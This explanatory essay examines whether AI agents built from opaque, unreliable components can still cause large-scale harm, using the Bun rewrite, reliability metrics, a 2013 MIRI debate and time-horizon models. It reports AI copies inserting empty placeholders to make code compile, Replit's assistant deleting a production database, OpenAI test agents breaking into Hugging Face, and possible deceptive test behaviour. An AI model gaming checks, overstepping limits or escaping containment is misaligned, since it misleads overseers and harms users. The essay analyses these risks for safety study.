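# Can an AI system built from opaque, unreliable components still be dangerous?

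## What reliability, capability and opacity mean in an AI system

Companies now use AI systems to write software, search the web and answer customers, often with little supervision. These systems are built around a trained model that makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Nobody, including the model's makers, can fully explain how it arrives at its outputs. Some people conclude that AI built this way could never be competent enough to cause a catastrophe, because an error would derail any long and difficult task. Whether they are right depends on what kind of errors the parts make, how the parts fit together and how the harm would come about. Everyday words such as "reliable" and "capable" blur those differences.

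### The parts of an agent system

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing a file or running a program, and using the results to choose the next action. Its trained model is usually a large language model, which by itself can only take in text and produce text. Developers call the software around the model the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness supplies instructions and stored notes, carries out the actions that the model requests, and returns the results to the model. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, repeat this loop until the model delivers a result instead of requesting another action.

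A component is a part of an AI system that does one job, such as a trained model, one running copy of an agent, a tool, or a program that checks results. The system is the components together with the software and people that connect them.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large programming job from May 2026 in which the components were copies of Anthropic's model Claude. Sumner used them to rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, which consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. The new version is in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects several common kinds of memory error. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it, so his account is not independent, though he does list the mistakes.

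Before any translation began, Sumner and the model wrote two guides, one matching Zig patterns to Rust patterns and one recording how long the program needs each piece of memory. Separate copies of the model relied on these guides for shared information because they could not otherwise access what the others had worked out. For each Zig file, one copy used the guides to write a Rust version. Two reviewing copies, without access to the writer's reasoning, looked for reasons the new code was wrong, and a fourth copy applied their corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once.

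None of the code worked yet. The compiler, an ordinary program that turns source code into something a machine can run, listed about 16,000 errors, and the copies worked through them in the same pattern of writing, reviewing and fixing. More copies then repaired whatever failed in Bun's existing tests, which include over a million individual checks. Sumner watched throughout and changed the instructions when something went wrong. For example, when copies that shared a directory began undoing one another's work early on, he barred them from the commands responsible. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six platforms that Bun's developers test.

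It is hard to say how much of such a result is due to the model, because the harness also has a large effect. A model's capability is therefore a poor guide to the capability of a system containing it. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Scores for the same model differed by as much as 19.4 percentage points between the best and worst harness, nearly as much as the 22.8 points between different Claude models in the same harness. In the paper's own experiments on writing whole programs, better file-handling tools and specialised helper agents raised scores most consistently, while general-purpose helpers and automatic shortening of the agent's notes sometimes lowered them.

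### Why training produces opacity

A component is opaque when people cannot explain or predict its behaviour by inspecting its insides. If Claude writes a line of Rust and the compiler rejects it, a programmer can read the compiler's source code to find the rule that the line broke, but nobody can read Claude's insides in the same way to find out why it wrote the line.

Language models are opaque because of how developers train them. A language model is a very large calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, which start at random values. The training program runs an example through the calculation, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the gap. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Later stages work similarly but reward outputs that people or checking programs rate highly. Every stage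 scores only the outputs, so training doesn't push the numbers toward an arrangement that a person could read. In practice, each skill depends on a great many numbers that also play a part in many other skills.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also traces opacity to how models are developed. Developers arrive at a model's behaviour experimentally, over a large but limited set of examples, without designing its inner workings. Engineers who certify safety-critical computer systems often have to show that failures will occur less than once in a billion uses, which no amount of testing can show on its own, so they rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Without that understanding, they are left mostly with testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider enough only for everyday risks.

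An opaque component is not necessarily unreliable, since a model could be right every time without anyone knowing why. Being able to inspect a component doesn't make it reliable either. A spreadsheet with visible formulas can still be wrong in every row. Opacity limits what people can know about a component in advance, including whether its good record will hold on untested inputs. A system with opaque components may still have parts that people can inspect. Sumner could not inspect the model's reasons for writing a line of Rust, but he could read the line, compile it and run it.

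### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The agent might open the same files repeatedly until it reaches its step limit, and hand in nothing. It might hand in an obviously wrong function, such as one that crashes on its first call. Or it might hand in a function that sorts the list and returns the entry just past the halfway point. That function is right for every list of odd length, but given 1, 2, 3 and 10, it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The code is tidy and runs, and it passes if the developer tries it only on lists of three and five numbers.

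The function with the hidden error is a subtle failure, a wrong output that looks right and so doesn't stop the system or trigger an alarm. How much trouble a failure causes depends largely on its kind. A stopped component delays the work, but a simple monitor can catch it. Obvious errors can even be useful. In the Bun project, the 16,000 compiler errors served as a list of work to do. A subtle failure, however, carries through to the next step.

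Real coding agents fail in all these ways. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. On one bug, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the same search and read commands on all five attempts until it ran out of steps. The correct fix for another bug was to delete four lines that silently converted one type of data into another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet misread the bug report as a request for a warning message and kept the faulty behaviour. It submitted a fix on all five attempts, and none passed the project's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 misread the report the same way in seven steps.

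Such cases were common. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run and was right on 44% of them, and 68% of its failed runs came from bugs where all five of its fixes were wrong. For Gemini, which gave up more often, the figure was 16%. Mehta also repaired some of the bugs before giving the agents the original reports, so the right response was to change nothing. The agents edited the correct code on 60 to 90% of runs, depending on the model. The sample is small, newer models have overtaken all four, and Mehta grants that the tests are an imperfect standard of correctness. But an unreliable component's errors are not necessarily visible, or different each time.

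Whether a failure counts as subtle depends partly on the verifier, which is whoever or whatever decides that an output is good enough to keep. One test with a list of four numbers makes the median function's hidden error obvious. In the Bun project, the reviewing copies caught several bugs that compiled and looked plausible, including code that would have released the same memory twice. They missed others. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. One came from a line that reads almost identically in Zig and Rust. In the version of Bun that users receive, Rust deletes the whole line, including work that the program needed, while in the developers' debugging version the line runs as intended. The error got past two reviewers, the compiler and the full set of tests.

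Security flaws can go undetected in the same way. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines agents repairing code and reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 valid runs of seven agent frameworks, about one run in six. Tests and a language model's review were not enough to find these failures, even together.

A system can keep working when one of its components fails. Bloomfield and Rushby set out the usual engineering vocabulary, in which the failure of a part is a fault in the system that contains it. The fault makes some internal value or setting wrong, but the system still does its job if something corrects the error in time. Conversely, they attribute accidents such as Three Mile Island and the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket at least partly to unexpected interactions among parts that each met their specification.

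### Reliability and capability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on some attempts. Reliability is how consistently it does what it is capable of. Most published tests of AI systems report average scores, which mix the two.

Two systems that repeatedly attempt the same ten tasks can both average 60% in different ways. A steady system solves the same six tasks every time and never solves the other four. An erratic system has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt. After five attempts at each task, the steady system has still solved only six, while the erratic system has probably solved all ten at least once.

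| | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 6 | 9.9 on average |
| Tasks solved on all five attempts | 6 | 0.8 on average |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The erratic system is more capable than the steady one because it can do any task, but it is far less reliable. Someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a success would choose the erratic system, while someone who needs the same answer every day would choose the steady one.

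The last row uses outcome consistency, a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)², where pₜ is the success rate on task t and T is the number of tasks. A task that a system always solves or never solves contributes 1, a task that it solves 60% of the time contributes (0.2)² = 0.04, and a task that it solves half the time contributes 0. Five attempts give only a rough estimate. The erratic system would score about 0.23 on average, because chance alone can produce mostly successes or mostly failures in so few attempts. A system that always fails also scores 1, so the score is of little use without knowing what the system can do. The steady system's four failures show the limit of its capability and do not count against its reliability.

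Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability by consistency, but also by whether an agent still performs well when instructions are reworded or tools fail, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on general assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used two sets of tasks with one harness for each, and other harnesses might well give different results. It is still reasonable evidence that capability can improve faster than reliability.

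### Alignment

A system is aligned when it pursues what its makers intended. Alignment is separate from how much the system can do and how consistently it does it. Rabanser and colleagues do not measure alignment, and they warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and accurate about its own confidence while pursuing goals its user did not intend. A very unreliable agent could also be pursuing the intended goals.

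It can be hard to tell from a single output whether an AI system misread a request or was following a tendency it learned in training. When Sumner asked for all of Bun's new code to compile, copies of Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which removed the errors. They might have misread the request, or their training might have rewarded passing checks over working code. The placeholders would look the same in either case. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject long comments that excused workarounds, and the behaviour had stopped a few hours later, but this didn't show what had caused it.

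### Three routes to large-scale harm

Here, a system is dangerous if it can contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the lasting breakdown of institutions a country depends on. An AI assistant from the company Replit once deleted a customer's production database against instructions, which was damaging but well short of this threshold. The definition uses "contribute to" because people, other software and bad luck may also play a part in the result.

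The charity evaluator GiveWell set out the main possibilities in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), and although the overview is old, the possibilities have not changed much. One is that a system pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests. GiveWell, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, stresses that the worry is not about a system that misunderstands its makers. It concerns a system that pursues a flawed goal very well. GiveWell adds that losing control of a system in this way would seem to require broad abilities and a capacity to plan ahead and compare the likely results of different actions. Unreliability looks like a real obstacle on this route. The system would have to carry a plan through many steps, some of them against people trying to stop it, and one conspicuous blunder could give it away.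 (Researchers express how long a task a model can manage as its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.)

Misuse works differently because a person supplies the goal. A government might use AI for surveillance and social control, or an attacker might use it to break into computers. The person can also make up for some of the system's weaknesses by discarding bad outputs, trying again and doing the hardest steps by hand. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a human reviews their work. A malicious user can review a system's work too, though subtle failures would still hinder one who lacked the skill to spot them.

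In an accident, neither a person nor the system aims to cause harm. GiveWell cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour while automated programs did much of the trading. Unreliability offers no protection against accidents, because a failure may itself cause the damage. The amount of damage depends largely on what people have connected the system to.

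GiveWell's summary classes misaligned agents as accidents, which makes sense if the question is whether anyone intended the outcome. But judging the effect of unreliability requires separating misaligned agents from other accidents, because incompetence alone can cause an accident, while a misaligned agent does more harm the more competent it is.

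## The argument that an unreliable system cannot be dangerous

On 27 October 2013, five people met to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on making very capable future AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow there, and Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director. The other three were Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements, which all five approved, and an edited, partly paraphrased transcript. Steinhardt and Amodei voiced several parts of the argument that unreliable AI is harmless, though nobody set it out in full, and Yudkowsky raised some of the main objections.

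### The conversation of October 2013

Muehlhauser expected the quickest route to general AI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a kluge being a clumsy patchwork that happens to work. He and Yudkowsky thought that a safe AI would need a different design from the start. Amodei wondered whether this had to extend to low-level components. He pointed out that nobody designs image-recognition programs for safety or understands exactly how they work, but he doubted that an AI using such modules would necessarily be dangerous. It might perceive something wrongly, form a wrong picture of the world and behave unexpectedly, but he thought it could probably understand the module and its limitations, and build others like it. His doubt was about opacity more than unreliability, and he assumed that the AI would be good at engineering.

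Yudkowsky thought the danger of an opaque part depended on its job. In MIRI's transcript, he was "basically happy" to include a vision module that learns by a well-understood statistical method and only forms beliefs. He was more nervous about parts that choose actions, and most nervous about parts that choose how the system changes itself, because an error there could permanently alter the system's purpose. One of his examples was a procedure that tries many policies in simulation and keeps whichever worked best the last thousand times.

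Steinhardt objected that a system so blind might be unfriendly, "but also it just wouldn't function". Yudkowsky said he wanted to believe that, but that human brains are also just what worked in the past, and they still work even though they "break all the time". Steinhardt answered that brains are robust. If a surgeon removes a part, the rest keeps working, because hardly any decision depends on a single place. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but said that brains are robust mainly to the kinds of trouble they have already met, and that they cannot edit their own code. If an AI could edit its own code, he argued, any change could cause a critical failure.

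Steinhardt's defence of brains weakens the argument that unreliable parts make a system incompetent. If a brain works because its organisation compensates for failing parts, an AI might work for the same reason. But he denied that developers could make an AI this robust by blindly keeping whatever had worked before.

The sharpest disagreement was over an imaginary AI that makes people happy, at first by making them smile. Its programmers watch it succeed ten thousand times. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, and it fills the world with them without making anyone happy. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". He didn't believe that an AI with so brittle a grasp of happiness could have coped with a constantly changing world well enough to get that far. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between happiness and smiles.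 It had achieved its goal throughout, and the programmers had misunderstood that goal because they had seen only the AI's behaviour. He said that the more opaque an AI is, the more chance there is for things "to break in ways that you won't notice coming".

Amodei then asked how much room there was for an AI to have a mistaken picture of the world that "doesn't also completely cripple it". He suggested that a large fraction of the AIs that might otherwise end the world would make a crippling mistake first, so being safe and working might go together. Yudkowsky agreed about beliefs, saying that an AI that thought things fall upward would either correct itself or end up as scrap, because "reality bites back". Steinhardt asked why an AI that learned values much as it learns facts should be any worse at it. Yudkowsky answered that values get no such correction, so an AI can work without being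 safe, even though it has to work to be safe. If a tenth of its goals are wrong, no failed prediction exposes the error.

The distinction between bad beliefs and bad goals limits what incompetence can rule out. A system needs roughly true beliefs to carry out a plan, so bad beliefs tend to make it less dangerous, but a bad goal doesn't make it less skilled. This doesn't mean that developers will produce AIs with bad goals, and Steinhardt and Amodei still found the smiling-faces kind of failure implausible.

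They also disagreed about whether people would catch a hidden fault. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for software to run a laboratory that could cure malaria. The software works but also contains the seed of a second AI, which has a dull label and an explanation too hard for anyone to follow. Amodei expected tools that display the AI's internal state to reveal this, since the AI would predict different futures with and without the second AI. He called the difficulty of making AI transparent the "linchpin" of the debate. Yudkowsky said researchers first look for algorithms that work, and use them even when they are hard to understand. Steinhardt thought understanding grows alongside performance, because developers have to debug what they build. Yudkowsky's forecast fits today's language models better, since companies sell them without being able to explain them. Steinhardt was right that developers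 debug their models, though they do much of it by checking outputs.

Steinhardt thought that badly made AI could be harmful. According to notes of a later conversation (MIRI 2014), he told Muehlhauser that he would make the case for AI safety by pointing to "bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems" and to people's growing reliance on autonomous systems.

### Five premises

A complete argument that an unreliable AI system cannot cause a catastrophe needs more than anyone claimed in 2013. It can run as follows:

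1. A catastrophe requires a long series of successful actions.
2. Errors compound along the series, so every further step makes success less likely.
3. Opacity prevents people, and the system itself, from finding and correcting the errors.
4. Failures only reduce the system's competence and do no serious harm themselves.
5. The components do not get better.

Suppose an AI system tries to shut down a country's power grid for months. It would have to break into the computers of many companies, stay there unnoticed, learn how each network operates, and act on all of them at about the same time. Any of these steps might go wrong, and if nothing corrects the errors, the plan will almost certainly fail. If component failures only make the system less competent, the power stays on. If the components never improve, the same is true of every later attempt.

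The conclusion therefore follows, provided that nobody makes a huge number of attempts. The premises make success on each attempt very unlikely, but not impossible.

Neither sceptic at the 2013 meeting held all five premises. Steinhardt expected AIs below human level to have little influence on the development of later AIs, but people could still improve the components. Amodei expected an AI to build perceptual modules itself, so he had even less reason to think the components would stay the same.

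### What remains if a premise is false

Misuse and accidents may not require the AI system to take many actions in a row, since a person can carry out most of the steps, or one wrong command can be enough to cause harm. The argument would still apply to a misaligned agent that had to carry out a long plan by itself.

If the system can repeat a failed step without spoiling the others, errors don't compound, and a long plan takes more time and resources but can still succeed. Unreliability would then protect people only if there were some step the system could not do at all, or if a single visible mistake would get it caught. A plan that depends on secrecy has many steps where one such mistake would expose it. For example, an intruder who sets off an alarm can't always try again.

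The premise about opacity is too strong. In the Bun project, the compiler found thousands of errors in code that an opaque model had written. A narrower, more plausible premise is that errors survive when they are subtle and no verifier exposes them. The argument then has some force for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as predicting how a rival will react, but much less for tasks such as programming, where tests catch many mistakes.

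If failures can themselves do serious harm, as in an accident, the general conclusion does not follow even if the other four premises are true, and making a system less reliable could make it more dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues account for this possibility by scoring an agent's safety as 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation), where a violation is a breach of a rule such as not deleting data. The score reflects both how often the agent breaks a rule and how severe the results are on average when it does. They leave this score out of their overall measure of reliability because an average could hide a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

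If the components do get better, the argument supports only a claim about timing.

### Harmless or only delayed

The weaker claim is that unreliability delays danger, because a system can't carry out a catastrophic plan until its components, or the way they fit together, are good enough. Yudkowsky could accept this. When Amodei suggested that dangerous AIs might fail first, Yudkowsky replied that this had been happening for sixty years, during which AIs had been too weak to destroy the world because they understood so little of it. We would expect the same record whether unreliability prevents the danger or only postpones it, so the record can't show which is true.

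Amodei's suggestion applied only to a large fraction of dangerous AIs. Developers also often repair a system that fails. If they fix the mistakes that made it ineffective but leave a flawed goal in place, the repaired system is more dangerous than the broken one.

A delay can still be very valuable if people use it well. Karnofsky thought the hardest safety problems would become much easier once researchers had better AI tools and real systems to experiment on. Amodei thought people would stop following an AI's advice if it went wrong gradually, and that the dangerous case was a run of good advice followed by one catastrophic recommendation. Yudkowsky said he would be more optimistic if he expected AI disasters to grow gradually, so that people could chart them and prepare, but he didn't expect this. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on whether early failures are as obvious as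 a deleted database, because people can't learn from errors they don't notice.

### The recent case: organisations will reject unreliable systems

The fullest recent version of the sceptical view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform economies over decades. One reason is what they call the "capability-reliability gap". AlphaZero could learn chess and other games in hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took over two decades because developers had to keep each round of learning on real roads safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same gap has held back AI agents.

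Their argument about safety depends on how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in less important decisions before it gets power over important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Poorly controlled AI, they argue, would be "too error prone to make business sense". They apply similar reasoning to agents that learn to maximise a single score over a long period, such as a boat-racing program that circled forever to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. They expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real-world situations.

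This argument differs from the one with five premises, parts of which Narayanan and Kapoor reject outright. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. In a later guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in laws, institutions and the time people take to change how they work, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

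They also think people can catch errors in opaque systems, and they recommend audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and simpler, more reliable AI systems that oversee the more capable ones. When they discuss misaligned agents, they come close to the premise that failures only reduce competence, but not when they discuss accidents. They concede that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data, although they consider such a concentration of power the bigger problem. They leave military AI out of their analysis. Their case relies mainly on people keeping unreliable systems away from important decisions, not on errors multiplying over a long plan.

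The history of self-driving cars gives this argument some support. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts Waymo, which was cautious and became the safety leader, with Cruise, which lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety helped cause these failures. The sample is small, but their explanation is plausible because a crash is easy to see and can usually be traced to the car.

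Two of their other examples show where such screening fails. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis in old records but didn't help predict new cases. In the other example, social media, they report that researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and that neither competition nor regulators have dealt with it well. Organisations can reject a system for failures that they notice and can trace to it, but they may not notice subtle failures until after they have adopted it.

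A system that behaved well during tests in order to gain power later would also pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They treat it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, partly because defenders can examine a system's internals. How much that helps depends on how well researchers can interpret those opaque internals.

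People can also come to depend on a system that isn't very reliable. The forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* points out that people already build on AI tools that often fail, because the tools are still useful. It compares this to Ireland's dependence on the potato, which seemed an excellent crop until blight destroyed it. Unlike the sceptics, the post concludes from this unreliability that the more a society relies on AI, the more harm a sudden failure could do. The comparison doesn't establish how likely such a failure is, but it does give a reason why people might adopt systems that don't deserve trust.

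Harm can also occur before anyone adopts a system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a testing environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classes the attack as an accident. Tests can keep an unsafe system out of use, but the system can still cause harm during testing if the tests are not safe.

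## How errors add up over a long task

The argument that unreliable AI is harmless depends on errors compounding, so that a long enough task almost always fails. Suppose a task has n steps, all of them have to succeed, and nothing can repair a mistake. If the error rate on each step is ε, the chance of completing the task is

P = (1 − ε)ⁿ

A system with a 1% chance of error at each step gets through 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. It gets through 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time, or about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance of getting through 1,000 steps, it would need an error rate of about one in 1,400 steps. For a 90% chance, it would need about one in 9,500.

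This holds even if the errors aren't independent, as long as ε is the chance of a mistake on a step when every earlier step went right. Errors after the first don't change the result, because the task has already failed. The result depends more on the assumptions that every step is necessary and that nobody can repair an error.

### The half-life model

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so researchers measure their length by how long a skilled person would need. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a version of the compounding formula for this measure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work that the task contains. Its success rate then falls with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

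P(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50% time horizon, which Ord calls its half-life. Under this formula, an agent that can do a day's work can't simply repeat it to produce two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The same formula gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is T × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32T. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of T, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

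Ord found that this curve fitted data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He did not claim the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

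### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks, and defines each task's length as the average time they take when they succeed. For some tasks it uses estimates instead. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff then run an agent six times on each task, score the results automatically and check for cheating. They fit a curve to the success rates, with task length on a logarithmic scale, and find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

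A 50% horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, like freelancers on their first day, so their two hours aren't equivalent to two hours of an experienced employee's work.

METR needs enough tasks that an agent usually fails to find the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. It began to run out of such tasks in early 2026. It estimated a length of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even its enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice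 that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and warned in the rest of the title that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. For example, METR's staff asked them to design new tests of AI systems and found none of the designs useful.

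### Testing the half-life model

If the half-life model is right, an agent's 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates for four models. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and METR's figures for GPT-5 come from a forum comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo 2025). METR has since expanded its task set and corrected a calculation error, so its current values for the older models differ somewhat.

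| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon estimated by METR | METR's 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

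Every estimate is below the prediction. Ord attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's small shortfall to noise, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached less than a third of the predicted length. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), also reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts they would be about three times shorter. Agents therefore fail on short tasks more often than they would if their failure rate were constant.

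One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the other half, and that the half-life model is exactly right for each group. Averaged over the tasks, its 50% horizon is 3 hours 14 minutes. The half-life model would then predict an 80% horizon of 63 minutes, but the true figure is 41 minutes, because the hard tasks lower the success rate even at short lengths.

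In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails every attempt at a task probably does so because it lacks an ability the task requires, not because small risks add up over many steps, so it might also fail a shorter task of the same kind.

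The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within this range, where a small change in success rate can correspond to a large change in task length. Part of the gap for this model may therefore come from the way METR measures task length.

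### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He adopted another researcher's analysis of METR's data, which uses a more flexible survival curve, P(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the overall scale. When k is 1, this is the half-life model. The risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37, which would mean that a person who gets through the start of a task rarely fails later.

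A k of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that gives 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's 27 minutes but still too long. Ord says he is puzzled by this model. He also warns that the 99% horizon is very uncertain, because this curve gives a horizon about a twentieth as long as METR's curve gives, and both fit the data about equally well.

A falling risk would undermine the premise that errors compound, since an agent would become less likely to fail with each step it completed. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the risk is constant within each task, because the hard tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths and the easy ones for most of the successes at greater lengths. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that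 curves like those fitted to METR's data can never rule it out, and that they are even compatible with a risk that rises during each task.

Zhao proposes looking instead at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task. This is true however much tasks vary in difficulty, if the mix of difficulties is the same at both lengths. The single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours if the risk falls during a task, and shorter if the risk rises.

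In METR's data, the matching task was typically only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long for the leading models, which suggests a rising risk. None of Zhao's main analyses found clear evidence of a falling one. But the evidence for a rising risk is weaker than these figures suggest. In METR's newer data, it disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were timed on, and it depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that runs of the same task don't share a hidden cause of success or failure.

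Even a clear result could mean either that mistakes build up during a task or that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Telling these apart requires giving an agent the same task at several lengths.

### How an agent's own mistakes affect it

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. To separate the two, they removed the need to plan. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn it was given one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total, so the task got longer without getting harder.

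Their starting point was the compounding formula, turned round to give the number of steps that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. For a 50% success rate it is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% this rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,900. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times longer, even though on a test of single steps it looks like a sign that progress is running out. Because errors compound, long tasks are hard for an unreliable system, but small improvements in accuracy also extend its reach considerably. Each time developers halve the error rate, the length of task the model can complete roughly doubles.

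In the experiment, larger models kept an accurate total for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn. But accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on. One possible cause was the growing amount of text the model had to take into account. Another was the model's own earlier mistakes. To test this second cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record held, the more often the model got the next step wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model continues the text it is given, so mistakes in that text make further mistakes more likely.

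Making the models larger did not remove self-conditioning. Models that had learned to write out their reasoning before answering largely avoided it, and could also complete far more steps in a single turn. Most leading agents now reason this way, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for them. The task is also artificial, and real agents get error messages and test results that might interrupt a run of mistakes.

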